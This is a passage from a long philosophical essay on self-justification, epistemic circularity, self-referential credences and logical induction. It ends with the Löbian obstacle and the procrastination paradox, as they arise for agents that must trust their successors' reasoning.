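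The reasoning would be circular if stages 1 and 3 already relied on Con(PA). Horsten answers that both inductions can take place in theories that prove no new sentences of arithmetic. The formula at stage 3 also matters, because if she had described provability as "Prov(x) and ZFC is consistent", she could have shown that the description was correct only by assuming that ZFC is consistent.

The mathematician never argues that PA is consistent. She forms the new belief at stage 2 without independent justification, and Horsten holds that she is entitled to it. He uses "entitled" in a sense that comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, for whom entitlement is a warrant for belief. Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, trace the term to both Burge and Wright, who developed it separately.

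Horsten claims only that reflection *can* lead to knowledge of Con(PA), so he rejects the stronger form of the implicit commitment thesis, on which anyone who accepts PA ought to accept Con(PA). A finitist can refuse the first step because the induction it requires is not a finitist proof. A set theorist who applies the same process to ZFC may prefer to weaken her commitment at stage 2. Horsten knows mathematicians who have done this, and says it makes no visible difference to their work.

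One worry is that the mathematician believes PA is consistent only because she has decided to keep relying on it. As in Brauer's example of the frozen lake, relying on something is not evidence for it. Horsten answers that her entitlement to this belief depends on her prior justification for the axioms. He contrasts her with someone who follows a guru simply because they assume he is holy. If they reflect on this and come to believe that the guru is reliable, they are not entitled to that belief, because they had no justification for trusting him.

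This restriction is sensible, but nearly everything then depends on what justifies the axioms, which Horsten deliberately leaves open. His method may extend a warrant that someone already has, but it does not test whether they have one. Frege could have gone through the same three stages with his inconsistent axioms without finding any sign of the inconsistency.

### Alston on epistemic circularity

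William Alston defends arguments that use a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he considers a simple argument for trusting the senses. Someone collects many perceptual beliefs, checks each one, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. For example, they might record that a person believed there was a goldfinch outside the window, and that there was one.

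But nobody can check this entry without looking. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Pointing out that science makes successful predictions doesn't help either, because people find out by observation whether predictions succeed.

Alston calls the argument about perception *epistemically circular*, meaning that a person has to rely on the truth of its conclusion to accept its premises. The argument is not *logically circular*, because its conclusion, that perception is reliable, is not one of its premises.

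Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a belief is justified whenever it rests on how things appear to the senses and there are no overriding reasons against it. A person can then be justified in believing that there was a goldfinch without already being justified in believing that perception is reliable. The premises are therefore justified independently of the conclusion, and they can justify it.

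Wright disagrees about the premises. He holds that experience justifies beliefs about the world only for someone who already has warrant for the relevant cornerstones. *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* (Wright 2012) distinguishes two principles that philosophers used to treat as one. *Closure* is roughly the principle that if the premises of a valid argument are warranted, the conclusion is too. *Transmission* is the stronger principle that a person can acquire warrant for the conclusion by going through the argument. The inference from "I have hands" to "there is a material world" may satisfy closure without transmitting any warrant.

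Alston argues against requiring prior justification. Suppose experience justifies a belief only in combination with a justified belief that experience is reliable. By the same reasoning, this combination should justify nothing without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. Alston asks why, if the demand can stop at some point, it could not stop at the start. This seems a strong reply to anyone who demands a justified belief at every stage, but it is less effective against Wright, who ends the regress with an entitlement that requires no evidence.

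Alston accepts that these arguments cannot rationally convince someone who doubts the senses even in practice, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. But they can reassure someone who continues to rely on perception and wonders whether there are good reasons to.

They also cannot provide *fully reflective justification*, in which a person gives an argument for every premise they use. If asked why the belief about the goldfinch is justified, the person will cite the principle that perceptual beliefs normally are. In Alston's view, this principle is true only if perception is reliable, so defending it requires the premise that perception is reliable. That is the claim the person set out to justify, so the argument becomes logically circular. Alston concludes that no belief can have fully reflective justification, although many beliefs are justified.

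### Yudkowsky and Demski on circles

Yudkowsky reaches a similar position in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He expects the future to resemble the past because this expectation has usually worked. If he assumes that the universe is simple, he can explain why it works and how evolution could have produced brains that observe such a universe fairly accurately. He admits that this explanation goes in a loop. But he argues that people can examine their minds only by using them, and that they should use everything they know to do so.

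Yudkowsky uses an example to show that some circles are bad. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it: everything on this sheet is true, and the mass of a helium atom is 20 grams. Someone who believed the sheet would find that it supported itself. But no process connects the sheet with actual helium atoms, so it could be right only by a miraculous coincidence. Evolution and observation, by contrast, could plausibly make beliefs match the world. Yudkowsky calls acceptable circles "reflective loops" and thinks that common sense can distinguish them from circular logic.

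Demski's *Circular Reasoning* (2024) goes further in defending circular arguments. Its example is Bob, who believes in God because of the Bible and believes the Bible because God inspired it. Circular arguments are logically valid, since A implies A. They are bad at persuading people who do not already accept the conclusion, but Bob may only be explaining what he thinks. Demski advises anyone who disagrees with Bob to dispute his premises rather than the circularity.

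Demski also claims that a valid circular argument is slight evidence for its conclusion. Working through a set of beliefs might reveal a contradiction, which would be a reason to reject them. By the laws of probability, if finding a contradiction would lower a person's credence, then failing to find one must raise it. Suppose that someone has credence 0.2 in a view, and thinks that a check has a 10% chance of exposing a contradiction if the view is false and no chance if it is true. If the check finds nothing, the new credence is

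0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.217.

The increase comes from the check, so it does not matter whether the argument is circular. Repeating the same check adds nothing. Demski also warns against counting evidence twice. Bob would do this if his belief in the Bible strengthened his belief in God, which then strengthened his belief in the Bible, and so on.

Demski treats coherence as a necessary condition for rational belief. It rules out some sets of beliefs but does not determine which of the rest to hold. He adds that coherent views are equally justified from their own perspectives, but not all equally true or good.

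Demski mainly criticizes Yudkowsky for not saying which loops are acceptable. He finds two suggestions in the essay, which he thinks may conflict. One is to use all available information, in which case circular arguments need no special treatment. The other is to allow only loops that pass through claims about how people form beliefs. This gives those claims a special status, which Demski considers a form of foundationalism.

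The criticism seems fair. Yudkowsky's demand for a process that connects beliefs with the world is the closest he comes to a criterion, but a religious believer can claim such a process by saying that God put the faith in their mind. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply and points to errors in the Bible, such as its claim that grasshoppers have four legs. This is a good argument against the believer's premises, but it doesn't identify a difference in structure between the two loops.

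### Haack's example

The main objection to all these defences is that bad methods can support themselves too. Haack (1976) argues in *The Justification of Deduction* that the difficulties in justifying induction also arise for deduction. *Modus ponens* is the rule for inferring B from "if A then B" and A. The usual defence starts from the assumption that A and "if A then B" are true. According to the truth table for "if", B is true whenever both of these are. But concluding from this that B is true requires modus ponens itself.

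Haack compares this with a fallacious rule that she calls *modus morons*, which allows one to infer A from "if A then B" and B. For example, if it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street does not show that it has rained, because a pipe may have burst. The rule has a defence of the same kind:

1. Suppose that "if A then B" is true and that B is true.
2. On the truth table, a conditional is true if its second part is true. So the following is true: if "if A then B" is true, then B is true.
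3. The truth table also gives: if A is true, then, if "if A then B" is true, B is true.
4. Step 3 has the form "if P then Q", where P is "A is true" and Q is the conditional in step 2. So, by modus morons, A is true.

The philosopher Michael Dummett held that a justification of deduction need only explain why it works, because people already accept it. Haack objected that this standard would justify any belief that everyone accepted. In *The Grounds of Logic*, she later stressed that she had never thought modus morons was a good rule. Her example shows that bad rules can support themselves just as good ones can.

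A check for contradictions does distinguish them in this case. Step 2 lets one infer "if P then Q" from any true Q, and modus morons then gives P, whatever P is. For example, since 1 + 1 = 2, step 2 gives "if 0 = 1 then 1 + 1 = 2", and modus morons then gives 0 = 1. Anyone who accepts the tools used to defend the rule can therefore prove every sentence. Demski's test excludes the rule, but only for someone who accepts that a contradiction is a reason to give up a rule, and that principle is another tool.

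Wright's account also rules out modus morons, because the wet street gives people who use the rule sufficient reason to think it unreliable. For Alston, the circular defence could help only if conclusions reached by the rule were already justified, and they are not if justification requires a reliable method. Horsten would presumably treat the rule as he treats the guru. Alston's and Horsten's verdicts depend on facts about the rule that its users may not recognise.

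Modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, while modus morons sometimes does. Pruss (2012) points out that it does not follow that modus ponens is the more effective way of reaching the truth. The guarantee applies only when all the starting beliefs are true, and people usually start with some false ones.

### The crystal-ball reader

Suppose a woman asks a crystal ball a hundred questions and then asks it whether each answer was correct. It answers "yes" every time, and she concludes that the ball is reliable. Her argument has the same form as the argument about perception and contains no contradiction.

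On Alston's account, her premises are justified only if the ball's answers justify beliefs, and an unreliable ball's answers do not. But if the ball were reliable, and there were a true principle that its answers justify beliefs, the same argument would justify her conclusion. She cannot tell from the ball alone which situation she is in. On Horsten's account, she would have no entitlement unless she had some justification for originally trusting the ball. Yudkowsky would object that nothing she knows explains how a glass ball could contain information about distant events, but this objection relies on knowledge that did not come from the ball.

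Wright's conditions give different results depending on what she asks. If she asks about tomorrow's weather, she can check the answers by looking outside, which relies on presuppositions more secure than the ball's reliability. The second condition therefore fails, and she has no entitlement. But if she asks only about matters that nobody can investigate in any other way, she may have no specific evidence against the ball and no more secure way to test it, so both conditions appear to hold. Wright could reply that ordinary knowledge about glass balls is enough reason to distrust this one, but that reply would not apply to someone who lacked such knowledge.

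Demski's point about evidence shows what is wrong with her test. Passing a check supports a method only to the extent that an unreliable method would have been likely to fail it. A ball that always answers "yes" passes whether or not it is reliable, so its perfect record is no evidence of reliability. The senses can fail their own tests, as when a straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight, or when two witnesses disagree. Estimating how likely an unreliable method is to fail requires background knowledge, so this standard does not end the regress. It does give people something to look for when they assess a circular defence.

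By this standard, the long use of ZFC is some evidence that it is consistent, because mathematicians deriving theorems from it could have found a contradiction, as Russell did in Frege's axioms. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction by now if one existed, and ZFC does not supply that probability.

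## Assigning probabilities to statements about one's own probabilities

An agent that assesses its own methods by their track record needs credences about its own credences, such as the suspicion that its forecasts are usually too high. Probabilism permits such credences. But if the agent also knows exactly what its credences are, a paradox similar to the liar paradox follows.

### The probabilistic liar

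Let H be the sentence "my credence in H is below 1/2". The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence in any language that has enough arithmetic and a symbol for the agent's credences. Suppose the agent is coherent, so that it gives the same credence to provably equivalent sentences, and is certain of every truth about its own credences.

1. If its credence in H is below 1/2, the agent is certain of this. But this is what H states, so its credence in H is 1.
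2. If its credence in H is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of that too. It is therefore certain that H is false, so its credence in H is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no credence in H is possible. More thinking would not help, because the argument also applies to an agent with unlimited computing power.

The usual way to avoid the problem is to let credences apply only to sentences that do not mention credences. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, call this the typed conception and describe it as the normal one. It resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages and has a similar drawback. An agent under this restriction can assign a credence to the claim that it will rain, but not to the claim that its credence in rain is too high, and it cannot represent the question of whether its own method is any good.

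### Knowing one's credences to any precision

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent can keep nearly all of its self-knowledge. Their result came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the proof.

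The construction starts with a consistent theory T, such as PA or (if it is consistent) ZFC, and adds a symbol c to its language. Cr(A) is the agent's actual credence in A, and c(A) is the expression for that credence in the agent's language. An assignment Cr is *coherent* if there is a probability distribution over the models of the language such that Cr(A) is the probability that A is true in a model drawn from it.

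This definition amounts to three rules. Logical truths have credence 1, equivalent sentences have the same credence, and Cr(A) = Cr(A and B) + Cr(A and not B). To get a distribution over models from these rules, one goes through all the sentences in some order and builds a theory at random. If the choices so far leave a sentence undecided, one adds either the sentence, with probability equal to its credence given those choices, or its negation. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and it contains A with probability Cr(A). The draft's list of rules omitted equal credence for equivalent sentences, and commenters on the walkthrough noticed that without it they could not even prove that "A and B" has the same credence as "B and A".

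Exact self-knowledge would require that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

a < Cr(A) < b if and only if Cr("a < c(A) < b") = 1.

No coherent assignment satisfies this requirement. Let G be the sentence "c(G) < 1". Under the requirement, Cr(G) < 1 exactly when the agent is certain that c(G) < 1. Being certain of that means being certain of G, so Cr(G) < 1 exactly when Cr(G) = 1, which is impossible.

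Christiano and colleagues keep only one direction:

if a < Cr(A) < b, then Cr("a < c(A) < b") = 1.

The agent is then certain of every strict bound that its credences satisfy. It knows each credence to any finite precision, but it need not know the exact value.

Under this principle, H has a credence of exactly 1/2. If Cr(H) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that c(H) < 1/2, and Cr(H) would be 1. If Cr(H) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that c(H) > 1/2, and Cr(H) would be 0. The agent is certain that c(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but no strict bound settles which side of 1/2 the value falls on. It has credence 1/2 that c(H) is below 1/2, as coherence requires.

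In the models where H is true, c(H) is below 1/2 by less than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. This makes c(H) a non-standard number, like the extra elements in the models of arithmetic in which PA is inconsistent. The agent's self-knowledge is therefore wrong in models that carry half the total weight, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

### The fixed-point proof

The principle would be useless if no assignment satisfied it. The proof that one does has five steps.

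1. Let K be the set of all coherent assignments that give credence 1 to the axioms of T. K is not empty, because T has a model. It contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a member of K.
2. For each assignment Q in K, write down all the strict bounds that Q satisfies. That is, write down "a < c(A) < b" whenever a < Q(A) < b.
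3. Let f(Q) be the set of assignments in K that are certain of all these bounds. It is never empty, because one can interpret c as referring to Q's own values. It too contains all weighted averages of its members.
4. Suppose assignments Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, and assignments R₁, R₂, ... taken from f(Q₁), f(Q₂), ... converge to R. Then R belongs to f(Q). A strict bound that Q satisfies is one that the Qs satisfy from some point on. From that point the Rs give it credence 1, so R does as well.
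5. A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani states that under these conditions some assignment Cr belongs to f(Cr). This assignment is certain of all the strict bounds on its own values.

The sentence H shows what Kakutani's theorem does. Every member of f(Q) gives H credence 1 if Q(H) is below 1/2, and credence 0 if Q(H) is above 1/2. If Q(H) is exactly 1/2, different members give H every credence from 0 to 1. Plotted against Q(H), these credences form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 1/2, and a horizontal line at height 0. The drop crosses the diagonal, where the old and new credences are equal. Exact self-knowledge would remove all of the drop except its lowest point, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

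### What the theorem costs

The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute one, and no other proof could. If a program could approximate a coherent assignment that gives credence 1 to every theorem of PA, it could answer "yes" to every sentence that PA proves and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, which logicians have shown no program can do. The theorem is about an ideal agent of the kind probabilism describes, with unlimited computing power.

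The agent is also certain of a false sentence, G, which states that its own credence is below 1. If Cr(G) were below 1, the agent would be certain that c(G) < 1, and so would be certain of G, which is a contradiction. So Cr(G) = 1, and G is false. The word "loophole" is therefore slightly generous, because Tarski asked for a formula that agrees with the truth about every sentence, and "has credence 1" disagrees with it about G.

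The cost that matters most for a theory of rationality concerns the principle itself. Since c applies to the code numbers of sentences, the agent's language can state the whole principle as a single sentence:

for all A, a and b, if a < c(A) < b, then c("a < c(A) < b") = 1.

This sentence is true of the agent, but the agent cannot be certain both that it is true and that its own credences are coherent. From those two claims, the agent could argue that if c(G) < 1, then it is certain that c(G) < 1, and so c(G) = 1. It would conclude that c(G) = 1 and therefore that G is false. But it already has credence 1 in G. Because it is certain that c(G) < 1, it gives credence 0 to the conjunction of the two claims.

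In the inventory's terms, the agent endorses each true strict bound on its credences but rejects the combination of the general principle and its own coherence. It has a simple belief in its method without the reflective belief that would explain why the method works. According to the walkthrough, the principle can be weakened further, but nobody knew whether the agent could consistently assert about itself any version strong enough to be interesting.

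Another repair gives up the requirement that every sentence have a single probability. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, her construction may establish only that the probability is at least 0 and at most 1. She also argues that principles about introspection should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. *Infinitesimally False* applies the idea of infinitesimal error to truth rather than credence, by adding truth values that lie between the real numbers.

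### Axioms for credences about credences

Cieśliński and colleagues ask which general principles about credence a theory can contain when the credences also apply to sentences about credence, rather than looking for a particular assignment of credences. They keep classical logic throughout.

Theories that assign probabilities to statements about one's own probabilities may face a problem similar to one in theories of truth. Two plausible principles about truth are *factivity*, that if A is true, then A, and *necessitation*, that one may infer "A is true" from a proof of A. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", shows that they are inconsistent together. By factivity, if the liar is true then it is not true, so it is not true. This conclusion is the liar itself, so we have proved the liar, and by necessitation it is true.

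For credence, Cieśliński and colleagues keep necessitation and drop factivity. Whatever follows from the laws of probability and mathematics should have credence 1, but a person can reasonably be certain of something false. Some Bayesians accept *regularity*, the view that only necessary truths should have credence 1, but this implies factivity and so is inconsistent with necessitation in this setting.

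Their basic theory, RKf, has these axioms and rules:

- a standard theory of the rational numbers that includes PA, with induction for formulas that contain c;
- each sentence has at most one credence, which is between 0 and 1;
- a purely mathematical sentence has credence 1 if and only if it holds (one axiom for each formula);
- c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B), and c(A or B) is at least as large as c(A) and c(B);
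- c(not A) = 1 − c(A);
- from a proof of A, infer c(A) = 1.

This is close to ordinary probability theory, but it excludes most principles about self-knowledge. The table shows the result of adding each principle as an axiom.

| Principle | In words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If c(A) = 1, then c("c(A) = 1") = 1 | Whoever is certain of A is certain of being certain | Inconsistent |
| If c(A) < 1, then c("c(A) < 1") = 1 | Whoever is not certain of A is certain of not being certain | Inconsistent |
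| If c("c(A) < 1") = 1, then c(A) < 1 | Whoever is certain of not being certain of A is right | Inconsistent |
| If c("c(A) = 1") = 1, then c(A) = 1 | Whoever is certain of being certain of A is right | Consistent |
| If the theory proves A, then c(A) = 1 | Everything the theory proves deserves certainty | Inconsistent |
| c(A given that c(A) = a) = a, where this is defined | Given what one's credence is, it is the right one | Inconsistent |

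The first row shows how the proofs work. Let L be the sentence "c(L) < 1".

1. RKf proves that if c(L) = 1, then L is false. By necessitation, this conditional has credence 1. So if the agent is certain that c(L) = 1, it is certain that L is false.
2. By the added principle, if c(L) = 1, the agent is certain that c(L) = 1. By step 1, it is then certain that L is false, so c(L) = 0, which is a contradiction.
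3. So c(L) < 1. This is what L states, so the theory has proved L.
4. By necessitation, c(L) = 1, which contradicts step 3.

Step 4 applies necessitation to a result that depends on the added principle, which is legitimate only because the principle is an axiom. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their proof leaves open whether the principle could hold of an agent's credences without being an axiom. The second row shows this difference most clearly. It is the 2013 principle with an upper bound of 1, and the 2013 agent obeys it for every sentence, but a theory that has it as an axiom is inconsistent.

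The result in the fifth row again depends on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. RKf gives credence 1 to each of its theorems individually, but no consistent theory S that extends RKf can prove the general claim that all its theorems have credence 1. This holds even though the claim is weaker than soundness, since credence 1 does not imply truth. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to the negation of "if S proves D, then c(D) = 1". If S proves all conditionals of this form, it refutes D, so by necessitation c(D) = 0. It then follows from the conditional for D that S does not prove D. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, S has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Cieśliński and colleagues think that the general claim should be true of any reasonable theory. They leave open whether a consistent theory could prove a conditional version, on which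 the credence in A, given that the theory proves A, is 1.

### Trust in one's own credences

The last row of the table is the single-moment version of a popular principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He proposed that a person's credence in A today, given that their credence in A tomorrow will be a, should be a. An obvious exception is someone who expects to take a drug that will convince them they can fly. Van Fraassen thought the single-moment version should be uncontroversial.

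The principle is inconsistent with RKf. Take the sentence L again and suppose the agent gives positive credence to "c(L) = 1". By the principle, its credence in L given that c(L) = 1 is 1. But L is false if c(L) = 1, so this credence must also be 0. The agent must therefore give credence 0 to "c(L) = 1". That sentence is equivalent to the negation of L, so c(L) = 1. Since we have now proved that c(L) = 1, necessitation gives credence 1 to "c(L) = 1", which contradicts the earlier result that this credence is 0.

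The original principle also has a problem. Cieśliński and colleagues show that if an agent who obeys it will have exactly the same credences tomorrow as today, the agent cannot be certain of this. That is an odd requirement for a principle of self-trust to place on someone who expects no new evidence and has no other reason to change their mind.

These results, like the argument about H, depend on exact values. They show that a theory cannot express people's trust in their own credences as an exact equation that holds for every sentence, but they do not show that people should distrust those credences.

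### How strong the theory is

RKf's background mathematics already proves every mathematical sentence that RKf proves, and all of RKf's theorems are true on an interpretation that uses the ordinary numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues conclude that RKf is a safe background theory for debates about credence.

Cieśliński and colleagues judge RKσ differently. This theory replaces the rational numbers with the real numbers and adds countable additivity. It is consistent, and its purely mathematical theorems are true. It is also much stronger, because it can reproduce a well-known theory of truth that proves arithmetical sentences PA cannot. But like the union of theories in Halbach's example, it is ω-inconsistent, which they regard as almost as bad as a contradiction.

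This is awkward for Bayesians, because the theorems that make them certain of finding the truth in the long run use countable additivity. If they want both that certainty and credences about all their own credences, they get a theory that can't be interpreted as being about the ordinary numbers. They might avoid this by assigning credences only to grounded sentences, so that paradoxical ones have none, but Cieśliński and colleagues leave that option for later work.

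### Logical induction

None of this helps an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent needs credences in mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted, and coherence is too demanding a standard for those credences, as in the prime number example. The Dutch book argument is too demanding in the same way, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent does not can win money from the agent.

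Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the demand by limiting the bookmakers. Their framework has three parts.

A *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. By day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *market* sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence on each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so one can read the price as a credence.

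A *trader* is a program that chooses how many shares to buy or sell each day. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, one trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in proportion to the price difference.

On day n, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that simple logic and the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it.

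The criterion constrains prices well before proofs appear. Suppose a program can quickly write out theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the price of Aₙ on day n is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It would never risk more than 90 cents, and each purchase would earn at least 10 cents. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so the price of Aₙ on day n must tend to $1, even if the proof of Aₙ appears much later. Where there is no quickly computable pattern, prices follow frequencies. If nobody can quickly predict the digits of π, the credence that the nth digit is a 7 tends to 10%.

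Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such a market. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it does not trade. They combine the efficient traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the combined trader gains nothing.

Self-reference threatens this construction too, because a sentence can be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought this sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders have access to prices only to a finite precision. This restriction serves the same purpose as the strict bounds in the 2013 theorem.

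### What a logical inductor believes about itself

The market is a program, so the language of arithmetic can describe its prices. An inductor therefore has credences about its own credences. The theorems about these credences hold for sequences of sentences that a program can write out efficiently.

**Introspection.** Suppose an inductor's credence in Aₙ on day n lies between a and b, more than a small margin from either. Then, on the same day, the inductor has a credence close to 1 that its credence in Aₙ lies in that interval. If its credence in Aₙ lies outside the interval by more than the margin, it has a credence close to 0 instead. Over time, the margin shrinks to zero and these credences approach 1 and 0. The 2013 agent knows its own credences to any precision immediately, while an inductor's knowledge of its credences becomes more precise over time.

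**Paradoxical sentences.** Let Hₙ be the sentence "the price of Hₙ on day n is below p", for some p between 0 and 1. The price of Hₙ on day n tends to p as n grows. Suppose it were below p by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days. Hₙ would be true on each of those days, and anyone could eventually confirm this by running the market's program. A trader could therefore profit by buying shares for less than p that later paid $1. If the price were instead above p by at least a fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. When p = 1/2, the inductor ends up assigning about equal probability to the price being below 1/2 and to its being 1/2 or higher.

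**Trust in later beliefs.** An inductor's credence today equals its expectation of its credence on a later day, up to an error that tends to 0. As described in the discussion of radical probabilism, a bookmaker could profit from anyone who violated this equality. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an approximate version of van Fraassen's principle, in which the inductor's present credence in A, given that its later credence in A will be above p, is at least about p. The condition "above p" has to take effect gradually, counting only in part when the later credence is barely above p. A sharp cutoff would fail for a sentence stating that the inductor's later credence in it will be below 1/2, because the sentence is false if that credence is 1/2 or more.

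**Consistency.** If an inductor's deductive process publishes the theorems of PA, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1. The same holds for its credence about proofs in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. PA can prove each of these finite claims by a long calculation, so the earlier argument about buying theorems applies. The inductor becomes confident long before it could do the calculation.

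This falls short of belief in Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's credence in a sentence settles at 0 or 1 only with a refutation or proof. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so the inductor's credence in it settles strictly between 0 and 1, even as the inductor sees more and more proofs without a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their inductor cannot meet the philosopher's natural requirement that credence in a general claim approach certainty as the reasoner confirms all its instances. This requirement conflicts with computability and coherence in the limit.

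The theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", shows how much the two beliefs can differ. An inductor whose deductive process publishes the theorems of U becomes nearly certain that PA is inconsistent, which U proves, and also nearly certain, for each function f, that PA has no contradiction of f(n) symbols or fewer. Its expectations about proofs that anyone will ever check are therefore right, even though it wrongly believes that PA is inconsistent. As with Artemov's series, confidence in each member is a different tool from confidence in the general claim.

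### The limits of logical induction

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how soon the credences become good are poor, and that the algorithm is impractical. They also show that changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from those days and exploitation requires an unlimited one. The criterion therefore places no restriction on an agent's credences during its first million days. The criterion resembles Dawid's theorem in this respect, although it does not depend on the agent's own prior being right.

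The choice of traders also needs a justification. Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time partly because this is mathematically convenient, and they note that a stricter limit would yield faster but less capable inductors. The inductor also does not select which sentences to work on, and an agent with an urgent question about one sentence cannot direct the algorithm's effort towards it.

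A further objection to the theorems about self-knowledge is that an inductor does not know which program it is. The sentences in these theorems refer to the market by describing the program that computes its prices. The inductor learns that a program with this description has certain credences, but nothing in its language corresponds to "and I am that program". Similarly, a person could read an accurate biography of themselves without realising whom it was about. The theorems still hold, because traders need only run the program described and compare its output with the prices. But to use the information in a decision, an agent must connect the program's behaviour with its own choices, and the criterion does not make that connection.

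A logical inductor revises its credences after calculations every day, so it endorses a tool that conditionalisation rules out. It can also come to endorse its own criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in ordinary mathematics that their algorithm meets the criterion, and ZFC is strong enough for such proofs. An inductor whose deductive process outputs the theorems of ZFC will therefore become nearly certain that no efficient trader exploits the program that sets its prices.

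Meeting the criterion is a reason to trust the inductor only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, the published theorems would eventually rule out every assignment of truth values. There would then be no way to value a trader's holdings, so no trader could make an unlimited profit, and the algorithm would meet the criterion however bad its credences were. But if ZFC is consistent, the inductor's credence in Con(ZFC) never approaches 1.

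## Agents that must trust a successor's reasoning

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor or lets a later version of itself carry on, it must prove that this is safe too. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem makes this proof difficult, a problem now called the *Löbian obstacle*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as part of a wider problem, robust delegation. An agent that cannot reach its goals alone needs help from tools, successors or its own later self, and must make sure that the help serves those goals. In a harder version, the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

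### The Löbian obstacle

The simplest case is a successor that also acts only on proofs in T.

1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves: if the successor takes action a, then T proves "a is safe".
2. To approve the successor, the agent needs: if the successor takes action a, then a is safe.
3. Getting from the first claim to the second requires "if T proves 'a is safe', then a is safe", which is an instance of the soundness schema for T.
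4. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs this instance for every action.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves all these instances only if T already proves that every action is safe.

If some available action is dangerous and T is sound, T does not prove that every action is safe, so the agent cannot approve the successor. This is strange because the successor reasons exactly as the agent does. The agent could instead check each of the successor's proofs before allowing the action, but then it gains much less from having a successor.

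Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work this out for a more detailed design. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, an intelligent program that its designers do not fully trust. The agent takes a suggested action only if the suggester also supplies a valid T-proof that

expected utility of the suggested action ≥ expected utility of the fallback action.

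Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Suppose the suggested action is to become a new agent of the same design, with a fallback policy at least as good as the old one. The argument that convinced the agent's designers would also justify the new design, but it assumes that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T could supply this missing step only if it proved that no action was ever worse than the new fallback action, which would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy.

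In this model, the agent must also evaluate the choice to leave its own program unchanged. The obstacle therefore also affects an agent that only wants to rely on its own future actions.

### The procrastination paradox

One response is to give the agent a theory that contains its own soundness schema. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a theory down, but by Gödel's theorem the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent with this much trust in itself could behave. The agent wants someone to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice again with the same program. It reasons as follows:

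1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it, or have proved that it will get pressed even if I do not press it then.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. Either way, the button will get pressed, so I need not press it now.

The agent does nothing, and since the same happens at every later step, nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. ZFC does not prove the third line unless ZFC is inconsistent, so if the agent uses ZFC, the argument fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they require that any good repair of the obstacle not bring the paradox back.

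The informal argument for the paradox requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, and does not rely on the fact that an inconsistent theory can justify anything. Fallenstein found that a version of the paradox also affects the 2013 construction, which uses probabilities instead of proofs and lets an agent know its own credences to any finite precision.

### Chains of theories

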